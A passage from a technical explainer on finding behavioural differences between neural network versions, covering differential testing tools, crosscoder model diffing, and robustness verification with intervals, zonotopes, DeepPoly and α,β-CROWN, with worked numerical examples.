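The 6-bit copy is slightly more accurate than the original, but almost one in six of its answers differ from those of the 8-bit copy. Comparing accuracy alone would not reveal these changes.

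Even converting a model to another file format for use on a phone can change its decisions. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) reports that such conversions can flip a few per cent of decisions without affecting accuracy, and proposes a small set of test inputs to catch this before release. The distance between two models' output probabilities puts a mathematical limit on how many of their word choices can differ, but *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), which covers 802 altered models, finds that this limit allows several times more flips than compression causes.

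### Searching for inputs on which the copies disagree

A compressed model may agree with the original on every available test image but disagree on altered ones. *TensorFuzz* describes a digit classifier whose 32-bit and 16-bit versions agreed on the whole MNIST test set. Its search makes small random changes to images and keeps the changed images that put the network in a new state. This search found disagreements for 70% of the images it started from, while random changes without this guidance found none.

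*DiffChaser* (2019) makes the search more direct by targeting the boundaries between classes. Compression moves these boundaries only slightly, so most disagreements should lie close to them, where the original model scores two classes almost equally. Suppose a classifier outputs class A when 0.34·x1 − 0.26·x2 is positive and class B otherwise, and compression rounds the weights to 0.3 and −0.3. At x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0.2, the original and compressed scores are 0.118 and 0.09, so both versions output A. At x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0.6, the scores are 0.014 and −0.03, so the versions disagree. A search that pushes the original's score towards zero would soon find such a point.

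DiffChaser does this with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates over many generations:

1. Take an image that both networks put in the same class, and make 1,000 copies with random noise, limiting how far any pixel may change.
2. Run the networks on the copies, and stop if they disagree on one.
3. Otherwise, rate each copy by the gap between the network's highest class score and another high one, such as the runner-up. A smaller gap is better.
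4. Keep the best copy. Replace each of the others with a mixture of pixels from two well-rated copies, and change some pixels at random.
5. Repeat from step 2, for up to 100 generations in one of the experiments.

Unlike DeepXplore, DiffChaser needs only the output scores, not the weights. It can also target a particular wrong class, and it succeeded in 86% of attempts on one digit classifier and in every attempt on a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs.

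Later papers report better results than DiffChaser's. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) introduces DFLARE, which found a disagreement for every starting image across 13 compressed versions of one network, compared with 86.3% of images for DiffChaser. On one of these versions, with 500 starting images, DFLARE took 8.9 minutes and about 73,000 queries in total, compared with 6.1 hours and about 2.4 million queries for DiffChaser. *DiverGet* (2022) describes another search that finds more disagreements than DiffChaser, though which of the two finds its first one sooner depends on the network.

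DRFuzz, presented in 2023, looks for negative flips rather than any disagreement, and applies to updates as well as compression. It alters images using several mutation rules, favouring those that have triggered faults before. It also favours variety in the faults it finds and uses a generative adversarial network to keep the images realistic. It was tested on four small image classifiers and four kinds of change: further training, training against adversarial inputs, repair and pruning. According to a set of online reading notes, *Proj CDeepFuzz Paper Reading*, DRFuzz found on average almost 13 times as many faults as DiffChaser (1,177% more). DiffChaser was a weak baseline for this task because it was built for near-identical copies and does not aim for negative flips.

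These counts are useful for comparing search tools, but they are weak evidence of whether a compressed model is good enough. Unless the compressed model's decision boundaries exactly match the original's, a thorough search will find inputs that the two models classify differently, and many of those inputs are images that nobody would ever submit. The flip rate on ordinary inputs is a better guide to how many users will notice a change. The search is most useful for supplying examples to examine.

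Searching near the decision boundary can also miss the most worrying disagreements, those where the original model is confident. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022) confirms that most disagreements occur where the original is unsure, but it also reports a few where the original's top class led the next by more than 0.95 in probability. All of these came from TensorFlow Lite's 8-bit conversion.

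### Comparing the insides of two models

Flips show which answers changed, but not what the model learned. Model diffing compares the internal representations of two related models to find out. The simplest version runs both models on the same text and subtracts their hidden states at the same layer and token:

difference = h_new − h_old

Comparing hidden states position by position makes sense for a fine-tuned model and its original because fine-tuning starts from the original's weights, so each position usually keeps roughly the same role. In two models trained separately, the 50th number in one hidden state has no particular connection with the 50th number in the other.

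*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the activations of models before and after fine-tuning on a single narrow subject. The average difference on the first few tokens of unrelated text is enough to identify the subject. When the researchers added a multiple of this difference to the fine-tuned model's hidden states, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data. Mixing ordinary text into that data largely removed the traces, so the method may work less well on models trained for general use.

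The size of a difference is much less informative than its direction. Sheng and Lu tested whether questions with a larger shift in the hidden state were more likely to become negative flips. On MMLU-Pro, the size of the shift predicted negative flips with an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.71, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.82 to 0.85 for the new model's confidence.

A crosscoder gives a more detailed comparison. It learns one dictionary of features for both models, where a feature is ideally a recognisable concept, such as a request for medical advice. Each feature j has an activation fⱼ, which depends on both models' hidden states, and two vectors, uⱼ for the old model and vⱼ for the new one. The crosscoder approximates the old hidden state by the sum of all fⱼ·uⱼ and the new one by the sum of all fⱼ·vⱼ, plus a constant for each model. Training minimises

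loss = ‖h_old − approximation‖² + ‖h_new − approximation‖² + λ · Σ fⱼ · (‖uⱼ‖ + ‖vⱼ‖)

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The last term, called an L1 penalty, discourages the crosscoder from using many features at once, which makes each one easier to interpret. If uⱼ is close to zero and vⱼ is not, the feature appears to exist only in the new model.

The penalty can produce this pattern even when the feature is not new. Suppose a feature with activation 1 contributes 1.0 to the new model's hidden state and 0.2 to the old one's, and λ is 0.4. Giving uⱼ its correct length of 0.2 adds a penalty of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, while setting uⱼ to zero adds a squared error of only 0.2² = 0.04. The crosscoder therefore sets uⱼ to zero, and the feature looks as if fine-tuning had created it. A feature can also look new because the crosscoder uses a different set of features to represent the same concept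 in the old model.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares a base language model with its chat version and finds that both problems are common. The crosscoder with the L1 penalty flagged 3,176 features as specific to the chat model, but most of them failed a check of whether the base model really lacked them. The remedy, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of text and sets the rest to zero. Once a feature is kept, lengthening its vectors adds no penalty, so uⱼ in the example keeps its length of 0.2. Most of the features flagged by this version passed the check. They included features for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal, all of which a chat model could plausibly have learned.

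### Asking a language model to describe the difference

A much simpler approach compares only the two models' answers. A third language model receives pairs of answers to the same few hundred prompts and describes any consistent differences, such as the new version apologising more often or refusing more medical questions. To check a description, one can give the third model new, unlabelled pairs and test whether the description helps it identify which version wrote each answer.

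Comparing two models' outputs needs no access to the weights, so it works for commercial models and for models of different designs. It also measures behaviour that users see, whereas researchers still have to work out what a crosscoder feature means and whether it affects the answers. A study that uses a crosscoder should therefore show that the crosscoder finds something that comparing outputs misses.

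The baseline can only detect differences that its prompts bring out. If fine-tuning changed a model's answers only about one company, a few hundred prompts that never mention the company would show no difference. Comparing the models' internals can help find such changes. In the work on narrow fine-tuning, an automated investigator with access to the activation differences identified the subject of the fine-tuning better than investigators that could only question the models. However, the training of those models was strong and unusually narrow, which favours the internal method.

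### Inputs that nobody tested

All of these methods run the models on particular inputs, which limits what they can show about other inputs. If n inputs drawn at random from some source show no disagreement, one can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate for that source is below about 3/n. The 32-bit and 16-bit classifiers agreed on all 10,000 images in the MNIST test set, so the limit is about 0.03%. This is strong evidence about similar handwritten digits, but it does not guarantee agreement on any particular image. It also does not cover slightly altered digits, which come from a different source, and this is why a search was able to find disagreements near most of the images it tried.

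A crosscoder may find no new features only because the text it was trained on never activated them. Covering every input in a region requires a mathematical bound on the difference between the two networks' outputs, which the tools ReluDiff and VeryDiff compute.

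## Bounding outputs over a whole region of inputs

Abstract interpretation computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs, but these bounds are usually wider than the true range. How much wider depends on how the analysis describes the region. The two-neuron network from the first section has a true output range of [0, 2], and the three best-known ways of describing the region each give different bounds for it.

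### From points to shapes

The analysis starts with a shape that contains every input in the region, such as the square where x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1. It passes this shape through the network one layer at a time, then checks whether every point in the final shape satisfies the property.

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first analyser of this kind that could handle large networks. In one example, an attacker may independently brighten each of the 84 brightest pixels in an image of the digit 8. If pixel values are stored as 64-bit numbers, the attacker can produce more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ different images. The analyser proved in a single pass that the network classifies all of them as an 8.

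An abstract domain is the family of available shapes, and an abstract transformer is the rule for carrying a shape through one operation, such as a weighted sum or a ReLU. Gehr and colleagues compare three domains by enclosing the points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them covers nine points with whole-number coordinates. The zonotope they use, a shape whose sides come in parallel pairs, covers seven, and a polyhedron, which can have any flat sides as long as it does not bend inwards, covers five.

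Suppose we want to prove that the layer's first output is at least −2. This is true, since the smallest output from the four points is −1. But the box includes the point (0, 3), which gives −3, so an analysis with boxes fails to prove the property, though one with zonotopes or polyhedra succeeds.

The starting shape can also be too large. A box exactly describes a region in which each pixel may change by up to δ independently. If the limit instead applies to the Euclidean distance from the original image, the region is a ball, and a box that contains it also includes many images to which the property does not apply. For an image of 784 pixels, the corners of the smallest such box are √784 = 28 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball is. Albarghouthi notes that zonotopes and polyhedra cannot represent a ball exactly either.

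### Why sound layers make a sound network

Write γ(a) for the set of points that a shape a stands for, f for a layer, and F for its abstract transformer. The transformer is sound if, for every shape a,

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F(a))

In other words, running the layer on any point in the old shape gives a point in the new one. If the next layer g has a sound transformer G, then

g(f(γ(a))) ⊆ g(γ(F(a))) ⊆ γ(G(F(a)))

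The first step holds because applying g to a larger set cannot lose any results, and the second because G is sound. Repeating the argument for each layer shows that the final shape contains every output the network can produce. The property is therefore proved if the final shape lies entirely inside ψ, the set of acceptable outputs.

The designer of a verifier therefore has to prove each rule sound only once, and the proof then applies to every network built from those operations. Designers usually write these proofs by hand. *ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) presents a small programming language for writing the rules and uses an automatic solver to check that they are sound. The rules of DeepPoly, one of the most widely used methods, take 13 lines in this language, compared with thousands in an existing implementation.

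Composing layers preserves soundness but can lose precision. Any extra points that one layer adds to the shape go into the next layer along with the real ones, and that layer may add more.

### Intervals

The simplest domain keeps a lower and an upper bound for each neuron and nothing else. For a weighted sum, the lower bound uses the lower bound of every input with a positive weight and the upper bound of every input with a negative weight. The upper bound does the reverse. A ReLU turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. On the two-neuron network this gives:

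| Quantity | Calculation | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| h1 = x1 + x2 | [−1 − 1, 1 + 1] | [−2, 2] |
| h2 = x1 − x2 | [−1 − 1, 1 + 1] | [−2, 2] |
| a1 = ReLU(h1) | [max(0, −2), max(0, 2)] | [0, 2] |
| a2 = ReLU(h2) | [max(0, −2), max(0, 2)] | [0, 2] |
| y = a1 + a2 | [0 + 0, 2 + 2] | [0, 4] |

Every interval before the last row is exact, so only the final addition loses precision. For a1 to reach 2, x1 and x2 must both be 1, but for a2 to reach 2, x2 must be −1. Intervals do not capture the fact that both neurons depend on x2, so the analysis adds two maxima that cannot occur together.

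Albarghouthi gives an even simpler example, a network that computes x + (−x). The output is always 0, but for x in [0, 1], interval analysis gives the bounds [−1, 1].

### Zonotopes

Zonotopes keep track of what neurons have in common. The analysis writes each neuron as a centre plus multiples of shared noise variables, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1:

neuron = c₀ + c₁·ε₁ + … + cₘ·εₘ

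The neuron's range is c₀ plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of the other coefficients. The analysis computes weighted sums exactly, because it only has to combine the coefficients. For x + (−x), the coefficients cancel and leave 0.

The ReLU is where zonotopes lose precision. If the lower bound l of its input h is at least 0, the ReLU changes nothing, and if the upper bound u is at most 0, its output is 0. Both cases are exact. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and the analysis replaces the ReLU with a sloping band:

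a = λ·h + η + η·ε_new, where λ = u / (u − l) and η = u·(1 − λ) / 2

The top edge of the band joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The bottom edge is parallel to it and passes through the bend at (0, 0). The new noise variable stands for the unknown position within the band.

In the two-neuron network, x1 = ε₁ and x2 = ε₂, so h1 = ε₁ + ε₂ and h2 = ε₁ − ε₂. Both range from −2 to 2, so λ = 0.5 and η = 0.5. Then:

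- a1 = 0.5·h1 + 0.5 + 0.5·ε₃
- a2 = 0.5·h2 + 0.5 + 0.5·ε₄
- y = a1 + a2 = 1 + ε₁ + 0.5·ε₃ + 0.5·ε₄

The coefficients add up to 2, so y lies in [1 − 2, 1 + 2] = [−1, 3].

The upper bound is better than the 4 from intervals because a change in x2 that raises h1 lowers h2 by the same amount, so ε₂ cancels. The lower bound is worse because it is negative, and a sum of two ReLUs can't be. The bottom edge of the band falls below zero wherever h is negative, so the zonotope includes values that a ReLU never outputs. An analyser that ran both methods could keep the better bound from each and report [0, 3].

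*Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced this rule in the analyser DeepZ. AI2 had used more general operations. It cut the zonotope in two at h = 0, applied the matching branch of the ReLU to each part, and enclosed both results in a new zonotope. The parts of a cut zonotope are generally not zonotopes, so this method loses precision both when it cuts the zonotope and when it joins the parts.

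### DeepPoly

The tightest shape without inward bends around the graph of an unstable ReLU is a triangle with three sides:

- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ h
- a ≤ u·(h − l) / (u − l)

General polyhedra can represent this triangle, but they are too slow. The analysis has to solve an optimisation problem to find a neuron's bounds, and Gehr and colleagues report that analysing their smallest networks with polyhedra took several days.

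Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, introduced a restricted kind of polyhedron and an analyser, DeepPoly. DeepPoly gives each neuron one upper line, one lower line and numerical bounds. For an unstable ReLU, the upper line is the upper edge of the triangle. The lower line is whichever of a ≥ 0 and a ≥ h leaves the smaller area, which is a ≥ 0 if u ≤ −l and a ≥ h otherwise.

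Keeping both lower lines would make the number of possible bounds in later layers grow exponentially. A sum of p ReLUs, each with two lower lines, has 2ᵖ possible lower bounds. In the two-neuron network, there would be four (0, h1, h2 and h1 + h2).

DeepPoly gets its numerical bounds by back-substitution. It starts with the expression it wants to bound and replaces each neuron with that neuron's line, layer by layer, until only the inputs are left. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line of a neuron with a positive coefficient and the lower line of a neuron with a negative one. In the two-neuron network, u = 2 and l = −2, so the upper line is 0.5·h + 1 and the lower line is 0. Then:

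y = a1 + a2
≤ (0.5·h1 + 1) + (0.5·h2 + 1)
= 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 2
= x1 + 2
≤ 3

The lower bound is 0 + 0 = 0, so y lies in [0, 3]. Without the substitution, the analysis would have used the ReLUs' numerical upper bounds of 2 and got [0, 4], the same range as interval analysis.

The upper bound is still 3 instead of 2 because DeepPoly treats each ReLU separately. At x1 = 1, x2 = 0, h1 and h2 are both 1, so both activations are 1, but the upper line allows each to be 1.5. The full triangle wouldn't help, since it has the same upper line. A tighter bound requires considering the two neurons together or splitting the region into cases.

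| Method | Shape around each ReLU | Area of the shape | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Rectangle | 8 | [0, 4] |
| Zonotopes | Sloping band | 4 | [−1, 3] |
| DeepPoly | Triangle with one lower line | 4 | [0, 3] |
| General polyhedra | Triangle with both lower lines | 2 | [0, 3] |
| Exact range | – | – | [0, 2] |

### The same method from machine learning

Machine-learning researchers developed almost the same method without using the vocabulary of program analysis. Fast-Lin and its successor CROWN, both from 2018, compute two linear functions of the input that bound the output from above and below. They put a line above and a line below each unstable ReLU and work backwards from the output to the input, as DeepPoly does. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) names DeepPoly and CROWN as the main examples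 of a single approach.

Fast-Lin gives both lines the slope u / (u − l), so the two lines are the edges of the zonotope's band. It therefore gives [−1, 3] on the two-neuron network, as DeepZ does, and the DeepPoly paper notes that the two tools are equally precise on all feedforward ReLU networks. CROWN, like DeepPoly, lets the lower line have a different slope from the upper one. Any lower slope from 0 to 1 is sound, and later tools such as α,β-CROWN search for the slopes that give the tightest final bound.

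### Why neither zonotopes nor DeepPoly is always tighter

DeepPoly's triangle never has a larger area than the zonotope's band. The band has area u·|l|, and the triangle has area ½·min(u, |l|)·(u + |l|), which is at most u·|l|. However, a slight change to the example shows that DeepPoly does not always give better bounds.

If x1 can go up to 1.1 instead of 1, h1 and h2 both range from −2 to 2.1. Because 2.1 is greater than 2, DeepPoly switches its lower line from a ≥ 0 to a ≥ h. Back-substitution then gives y ≥ h1 + h2 = 2·x1, which can be as low as −2.

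| Method | x1 from −1 to 1 | x1 from −1 to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 4] | [0, 4.2] |
| Zonotopes | [−1, 3] | [−1.02, 3.18] |
| DeepPoly | [0, 3] | [−2, 3.18] |
| Exact range | [0, 2] | [0, 2.2] |

DeepPoly now has the worst lower bound of the three, although its triangle is still smaller than the band (4.1 against 4.2). It chooses each lower line from one neuron alone, but the best line depends on how later layers use that neuron and on which inputs give the worst final bound. In this network, the bound on y is lowest when x1 is −1, where a lower line of 0 is much better.

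The difference between the methods also appears in real networks. On one small digit classifier trained with verification in mind, DeepZ proved slightly more images robust than DeepPoly when the limit on each pixel's change was 0.10 or less. At a limit of 0.12, DeepPoly proved 70% of the images robust and DeepZ proved 53%.

### What each domain costs

Intervals store two numbers per neuron, so a pass takes only a few times as much work as running the network once. Zonotopes store a coefficient per neuron for every noise variable. An image of 784 pixels starts with 784 noise variables, and each unstable ReLU adds one, so a pass takes roughly as much work as running the network on a thousand or more separate inputs. Albarghouthi mentions that tools sometimes remove noise variables during the pass, which saves time but loses precision.

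Back-substitution is the slowest part of DeepPoly. For a network with L layers of at most n neurons, bounding one neuron takes on the order of n²·L steps, and bounding all of them takes about n³·L². For nine layers of 200 neurons, that is up to 360,000 steps per neuron and about 650 million in total, which takes a modern processor a few seconds. To save time, an analyser can stop the substitution after a few layers and use the numerical bounds there.

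DeepPoly was up to four times as fast as DeepZ, which uses zonotopes, on fully connected digit classifiers, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. It was usually slower than DeepZ on convolutional networks, whose neurons each receive input from a small patch of the image, because most of the coefficients are zero and DeepZ makes better use of this.

The classical domains of program analysis suit neural networks poorly because networks differ in structure from ordinary programs and have many non-linear steps, according to a 2025 survey by Singh and colleagues. Newer domains therefore give up some of the precision of general polyhedra so that they can handle far more ReLUs. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepPoly can analyse an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons on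 current hardware.

### Checking a classification

To prove local robustness, the analysis must show that the correct class has the highest score for every input in the region. A simple method bounds each score and checks that the correct class's lower bound is above every other class's upper bound. This method is sound, but it often fails even when the network is robust.

The worked example in the DeepPoly paper starts with the same two neurons as the network above. A second layer computes b1 = ReLU(a1 + a2) and b2 = ReLU(a1 − a2), and the two class scores are s1 = b1 + b2 + 1 and s2 = b2. DeepPoly finds that s1 lies in [1, 5.5] and s2 in [0, 2]. These ranges overlap, so comparing them proves nothing. But both scores contain b2, which cancels when one subtracts them:

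s1 − s2 = b1 + 1

Back-substitution on this difference gives [1, 4]. The difference is always positive, so the network always chooses the first class. A classifier with ten classes needs nine such differences, one for each incorrect class. This method also works with zonotopes, because their shared noise variables cancel when the scores are subtracted. It does not work with intervals, which do not record how the scores are related.

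### Proved, refuted or unknown

A verifier can give three answers. It can prove the property, find a counterexample, or report that it does not know. For the two-neuron network, with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1, the three domains give these answers:

| Property | Is it true? | Intervals | Zonotopes | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 0 | Yes | Proved | Unknown | Proved |
| y ≤ 3.5 | Yes | Unknown | Proved | Proved |
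| y ≤ 2.5 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| y ≤ 1.5 | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The last two rows show that "unknown" is not evidence against the network. The property y ≤ 2.5 is true and y ≤ 1.5 is false, but the analysis returns "unknown" for both because the final shape contains some unacceptable values. The analysis cannot determine whether the network produces those values or the analysis itself introduced them. In the first two rows, the network and the property stay the same, and whether the answer is "proved" or "unknown" depends on the domain.

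Refuting y ≤ 1.5 requires an actual input that violates it, such as x1 = 1, x2 = 0, for which the network outputs y = 2. Verifiers therefore often combine abstract interpretation with a search for counterexamples that uses the same kind of gradient calculation as DeepXplore. The bounds alone can refute a property only if every point in the final shape violates it. For example, an upper bound of 4 shows that y ≥ 5 is false for every input in the region.

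The share of images that a verifier proves robust is a lower limit on the share that are robust. If a verifier proves 60% of images robust, the true figure could be anywhere from 60% to 100%, unless a search has found counterexamples for some of the rest. Proven shares are even harder to interpret when comparing two networks, because one may have a higher share only because it is easier to analyse.

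### The first results

Before AI2, the leading verifier was Reluplex, from 2017, which is sound and complete but slow. Gehr and colleagues compared the two on fully connected digit classifiers, with a limit of one hour per property. They tested 60 properties on each network, combining ten images with six limits on how much bright pixels could be brightened, from 0.001 to 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reluplex performed well on networks with up to 600 neurons. On a network with 1,200 neurons, it proved 3 of the 60 properties, while AI2 proved 57 using sets of up to 64 zonotopes instead of a single zonotope.

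On the largest fully connected network, with 1,800 neurons, Reluplex proved none of the properties within an hour, though it found counterexamples to some, which AI2 could not have done. AI2 proved 11 of the 60 properties with intervals and 43 with single zonotopes. At least 32 of the properties that AI2 could not prove with intervals were therefore true, which is good evidence that many of those failures came from the analysis and not from the network.

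AI2 also handled convolutional networks, which no earlier sound analyser could. The largest had 53,000 neurons and classified CIFAR-10 photographs. Proofs took up to an hour for this network and up to a minute and a half for a smaller one that classified digits. On the digit network, for brightening limits of 0.025 and 0.045, AI2 proved 80% of the properties with zonotopes and none with intervals. Each collection had only ten images, so each image accounts for ten percentage points.

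Gehr and colleagues also used AI2 to compare three ways of training a network to resist attacks. Starting from each of 20 images, they followed the direction that one standard attack takes and found the longest straight line along which AI2 could prove that the class stays the same. The average length was 0.026 for the undefended network and 0.031, 0.042 and 0.209 for the defended ones. The much higher third figure suggests that the third defence works better against this attack, but a proof about one line does not cover images off that line. Some of the difference may also reflect how easy each network is to analyse.

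DeepZ and DeepPoly used a more demanding region, in which every pixel of the image may change by up to ε. Singh and colleagues tested both on the first 100 test images of each collection, leaving out those that the network misclassified even without changes. The table gives the share of the remaining images that each tool proved robust and its average time in seconds, on large convolutional networks:

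| Images | Hidden neurons | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97%, 5 s | 97%, 50 s |
| Digits | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79%, 7 s | 78%, 61 s |
| Digits | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37%, 17 s | 43%, 88 s |
| Digits | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97%, 133 s | 97%, 400 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50%, 39 s | 52%, 322 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33%, 46 s | 40%, 331 s |

The paper says that DeepPoly was always more precise than its competitors on these benchmarks, but the second row contradicts this. For the smaller regions, DeepPoly took several times as long and verified about the same number of images. Its advantage appeared as the regions grew.

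These networks had also been trained with DiffAI, a method that makes proofs easier, so the results reflect the training as well as the analysis. On networks with ordinary training, the regions had to be much smaller. With ε = 0.01, DeepPoly verified 69% of the images on a digit classifier with 1,810 neurons and 79% on one with 4,106, while DeepZ verified 46% and 58%, respectively.

For CIFAR-10 classifiers with ordinary training, the regions were too small to matter much in practice. DeepPoly proved robustness for between 53% and 84% of the images on three fully connected networks, with ε = 0.001. The 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital photograph are about 0.004 apart, so each region contained no such photograph other than the original.

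DeepPoly's biggest advantage was on networks that use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. It encloses the function's curve between two lines whose slopes depend on the ends of the input range. On a tanh digit classifier with 3,010 neurons, with ε = 0.015, DeepPoly proved 94% of the images robust, while DeepZ proved 1%. Part of DeepZ's apparent weakness must therefore have come from its rule for tanh.

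Singh and colleagues also proved robustness to rotation, which is harder to describe with a box. They computed the range of brightness each pixel could have as the image turned through a range of angles, and gave the resulting box to DeepPoly. For a wide range of angles, the box was too loose because it also included images that combined pixels from different angles. They therefore divided the range into narrower ones and ran a separate proof for each. If all the proofs succeed, the property holds for every angle in the original range.

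## Splitting into cases when the bounds are too loose

Intervals, zonotopes and DeepPoly all fail to prove that the output y of the two-neuron network is at most 2.5, although it never exceeds 2. Verifiers handle such failures by splitting the problem into cases, bounding each separately, and splitting again wherever the bounds are still too loose. With enough time this settles any property of a ReLU network, but every split can double the number of cases.

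### The worked example in three cases

With x1 and x2 between −1 and 1, h1 and h2 both range from −2 to 2, and the upper line for each ReLU is a ≤ 0.5·h + 1. Adding the two lines gives y ≤ x1 + 2, so y is at most 3.

Now split on the sign of h1. If h1 ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs zero, so y = a2 ≤ 2. If h1 ≥ 0, it passes h1 on unchanged, and

y = h1 + a2 ≤ h1 + 0.5·h2 + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3

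The bound for this case is no better than before. The worst point has merely moved to x1 = x2 = 1, where h2 is 0 and the upper line lets a2 be 1 instead of 0. Splitting this case on the sign of h2 removes the remaining error:

| Case | Upper bound on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole region | 3 | Split on h1 |
| h1 ≤ 0 | 2 | None needed |
| h1 ≥ 0 | 3 | Split on h2 |
| h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ 0 | 2 | None needed |
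| h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≤ 0 | 2 | None needed |

This proves y ≤ 2.5. The network has four activation patterns, but the proof needs only three cases because the bound for h1 ≤ 0 holds whatever the sign of h2. Covering several patterns with one bound makes the method usable on large networks. In a network with 100 unstable ReLUs, a bound that succeeds after ten of them are fixed covers up to 2⁹⁰ patterns.

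A verifier can also split the inputs. Halving the range of x1 gives an upper bound of 1.33 for x1 ≤ 0 and 2.67 for x1 ≥ 0. Halving the range of x2 within the second box gives 2.5 for each half, which is just enough. Smaller boxes help because they narrow the range of each h and so shrink the triangle around each ReLU. Splitting inputs works well for a network with five inputs, but for a colour image with 3,072 inputs, halving every range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Verifiers of image classifiers therefore usually split on neurons.

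### The convex barrier

The triangle is the smallest convex shape (one without inward bends) around an unstable ReLU, and even the triangle gives an upper bound of 3 here. Without splitting, no method that encloses each ReLU separately in a convex shape can prove a smaller upper bound.

Salman and colleagues described this limit in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). They showed that many existing verifiers approximately solve one optimisation problem, a convex relaxation built from such shapes. They then solved it exactly for a range of digit and photograph classifiers, using more than 22 years of processor time. The exact solutions closed little of the gap between the robustness that verifiers could prove and the robustness that attacks failed to disprove. Solving the same relaxation more accurately was therefore unlikely to help much.

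Considering several neurons together goes past the barrier. In the two-neuron network, |h1| + |h2| is never more than 2, so h1 and h2 can't both be large. It follows that

a1 + a2 ≤ 0.5·(h1 + h2) + 1

which one can check in each of the four activation patterns. Adding the two separate upper lines gives the same expression with 2 in place of 1. Since h1 + h2 = 2·x1, the joint inequality gives y ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2, the exact maximum, without any splitting.

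Such inequalities are hard to find in a large network. The joint shape for a group of neurons takes a lot of computation when the group is large, and there are many possible groups. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) mentions two compromises: approximating the joint shape, and adding cutting planes, which are selected inequalities that link neurons. Neither removes all the error, so the strongest verifiers combine them with splitting.

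### Branch and bound in α,β-CROWN

The general procedure is called branch and bound:

1. Bound the output over the whole region. If the bound proves the property, stop.
2. Otherwise choose a neuron or an input and split the region into two cases.
3. Bound each case, and discard those in which the property holds.
4. Split the remaining cases, and repeat until none are left, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

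The procedure is complete for ReLU networks, because once every ReLU in a case is fixed, the network is linear in that case and a linear program can compute the exact bound.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes the developers' summary of α,β-CROWN, a verifier from a team led at the University of Illinois. It computes CROWN bounds, which closely resemble those of DeepPoly, on graphics processors (GPUs). α and β are two sets of numbers that the verifier adjusts to tighten the bounds.

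The α values are the slopes of the lower lines. When x1 could go up to 1.1, DeepPoly chose a slope of 1 for both ReLUs, and its lower bound on y fell to −2. With an adjustable slope α for both neurons, the calculation becomes

y ≥ α·h1 + α·h2 = 2α·x1 ≥ −2α

Moving α from 1 to 0 raises the bound from −2 to 0. α,β-CROWN uses gradients to find good slopes, much as training uses them to find good weights. But an unstable ReLU has only one best upper line, so adjusting α does not help prove y ≤ 2.5.

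The β values make use of the split itself. In the case h1 ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs h1 and the second outputs at least 0, so y ≥ x1 + x2. Over the whole square this can be −2, at x1 = x2 = −1. That point doesn't belong to the case, because h1 is negative there, but back-substitution ignores this. The remedy is to subtract β·h1, where β is zero or positive. Since h1 is never negative in this case, the subtraction can only lower the expression, so the result is still a valid lower bound:

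y ≥ (x1 + x2) − β·(x1 + x2) = (1 − β)·(x1 + x2) ≥ −2·|1 − β|

With β = 0 the bound is −2, with β = 0.5 it is −1, and with β = 1 it is 0, which is exact. Any β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so stopping the search for a good β early can't lead to a false proof.

Zhou and colleagues prove that, for one such constraint on a box of inputs, checking the values at which a coefficient becomes zero is enough to find the best multiplier exactly. Here that value is β = 1. With several constraints, their method adjusts one multiplier at a time. In their comparison, one round of these adjustments took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while a commercial linear-programming solver, cut off after ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds and gave bounds of similar quality.

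Cutting planes enter the calculation in the same way, each with its own multiplier. Zhou and colleagues tested them on a CIFAR-10 classifier, allowing each pixel to change by up to 2/255. The verifier proved 47% of the images robust without cutting planes and 51% with cutting planes inferred during branch and bound. At most 65% of the images are robust, so up to one image in seven was still undecided.

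The choice of neuron matters because each useless split doubles the number of cases without making them easier, so twenty such splits would turn one case into about a million equally difficult ones. One popular rule is based partly on the constant in a ReLU's upper line, which is u·|l| / (u − l) for an input range [l, u]. For a range of −2 to 2, the constant is 1. For −0.1 to 2, it is only about 0.1, so splitting on that neuron would barely improve the bound. The rule is also based on how strongly the neuron affects the output.

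### Reusing a failed bound

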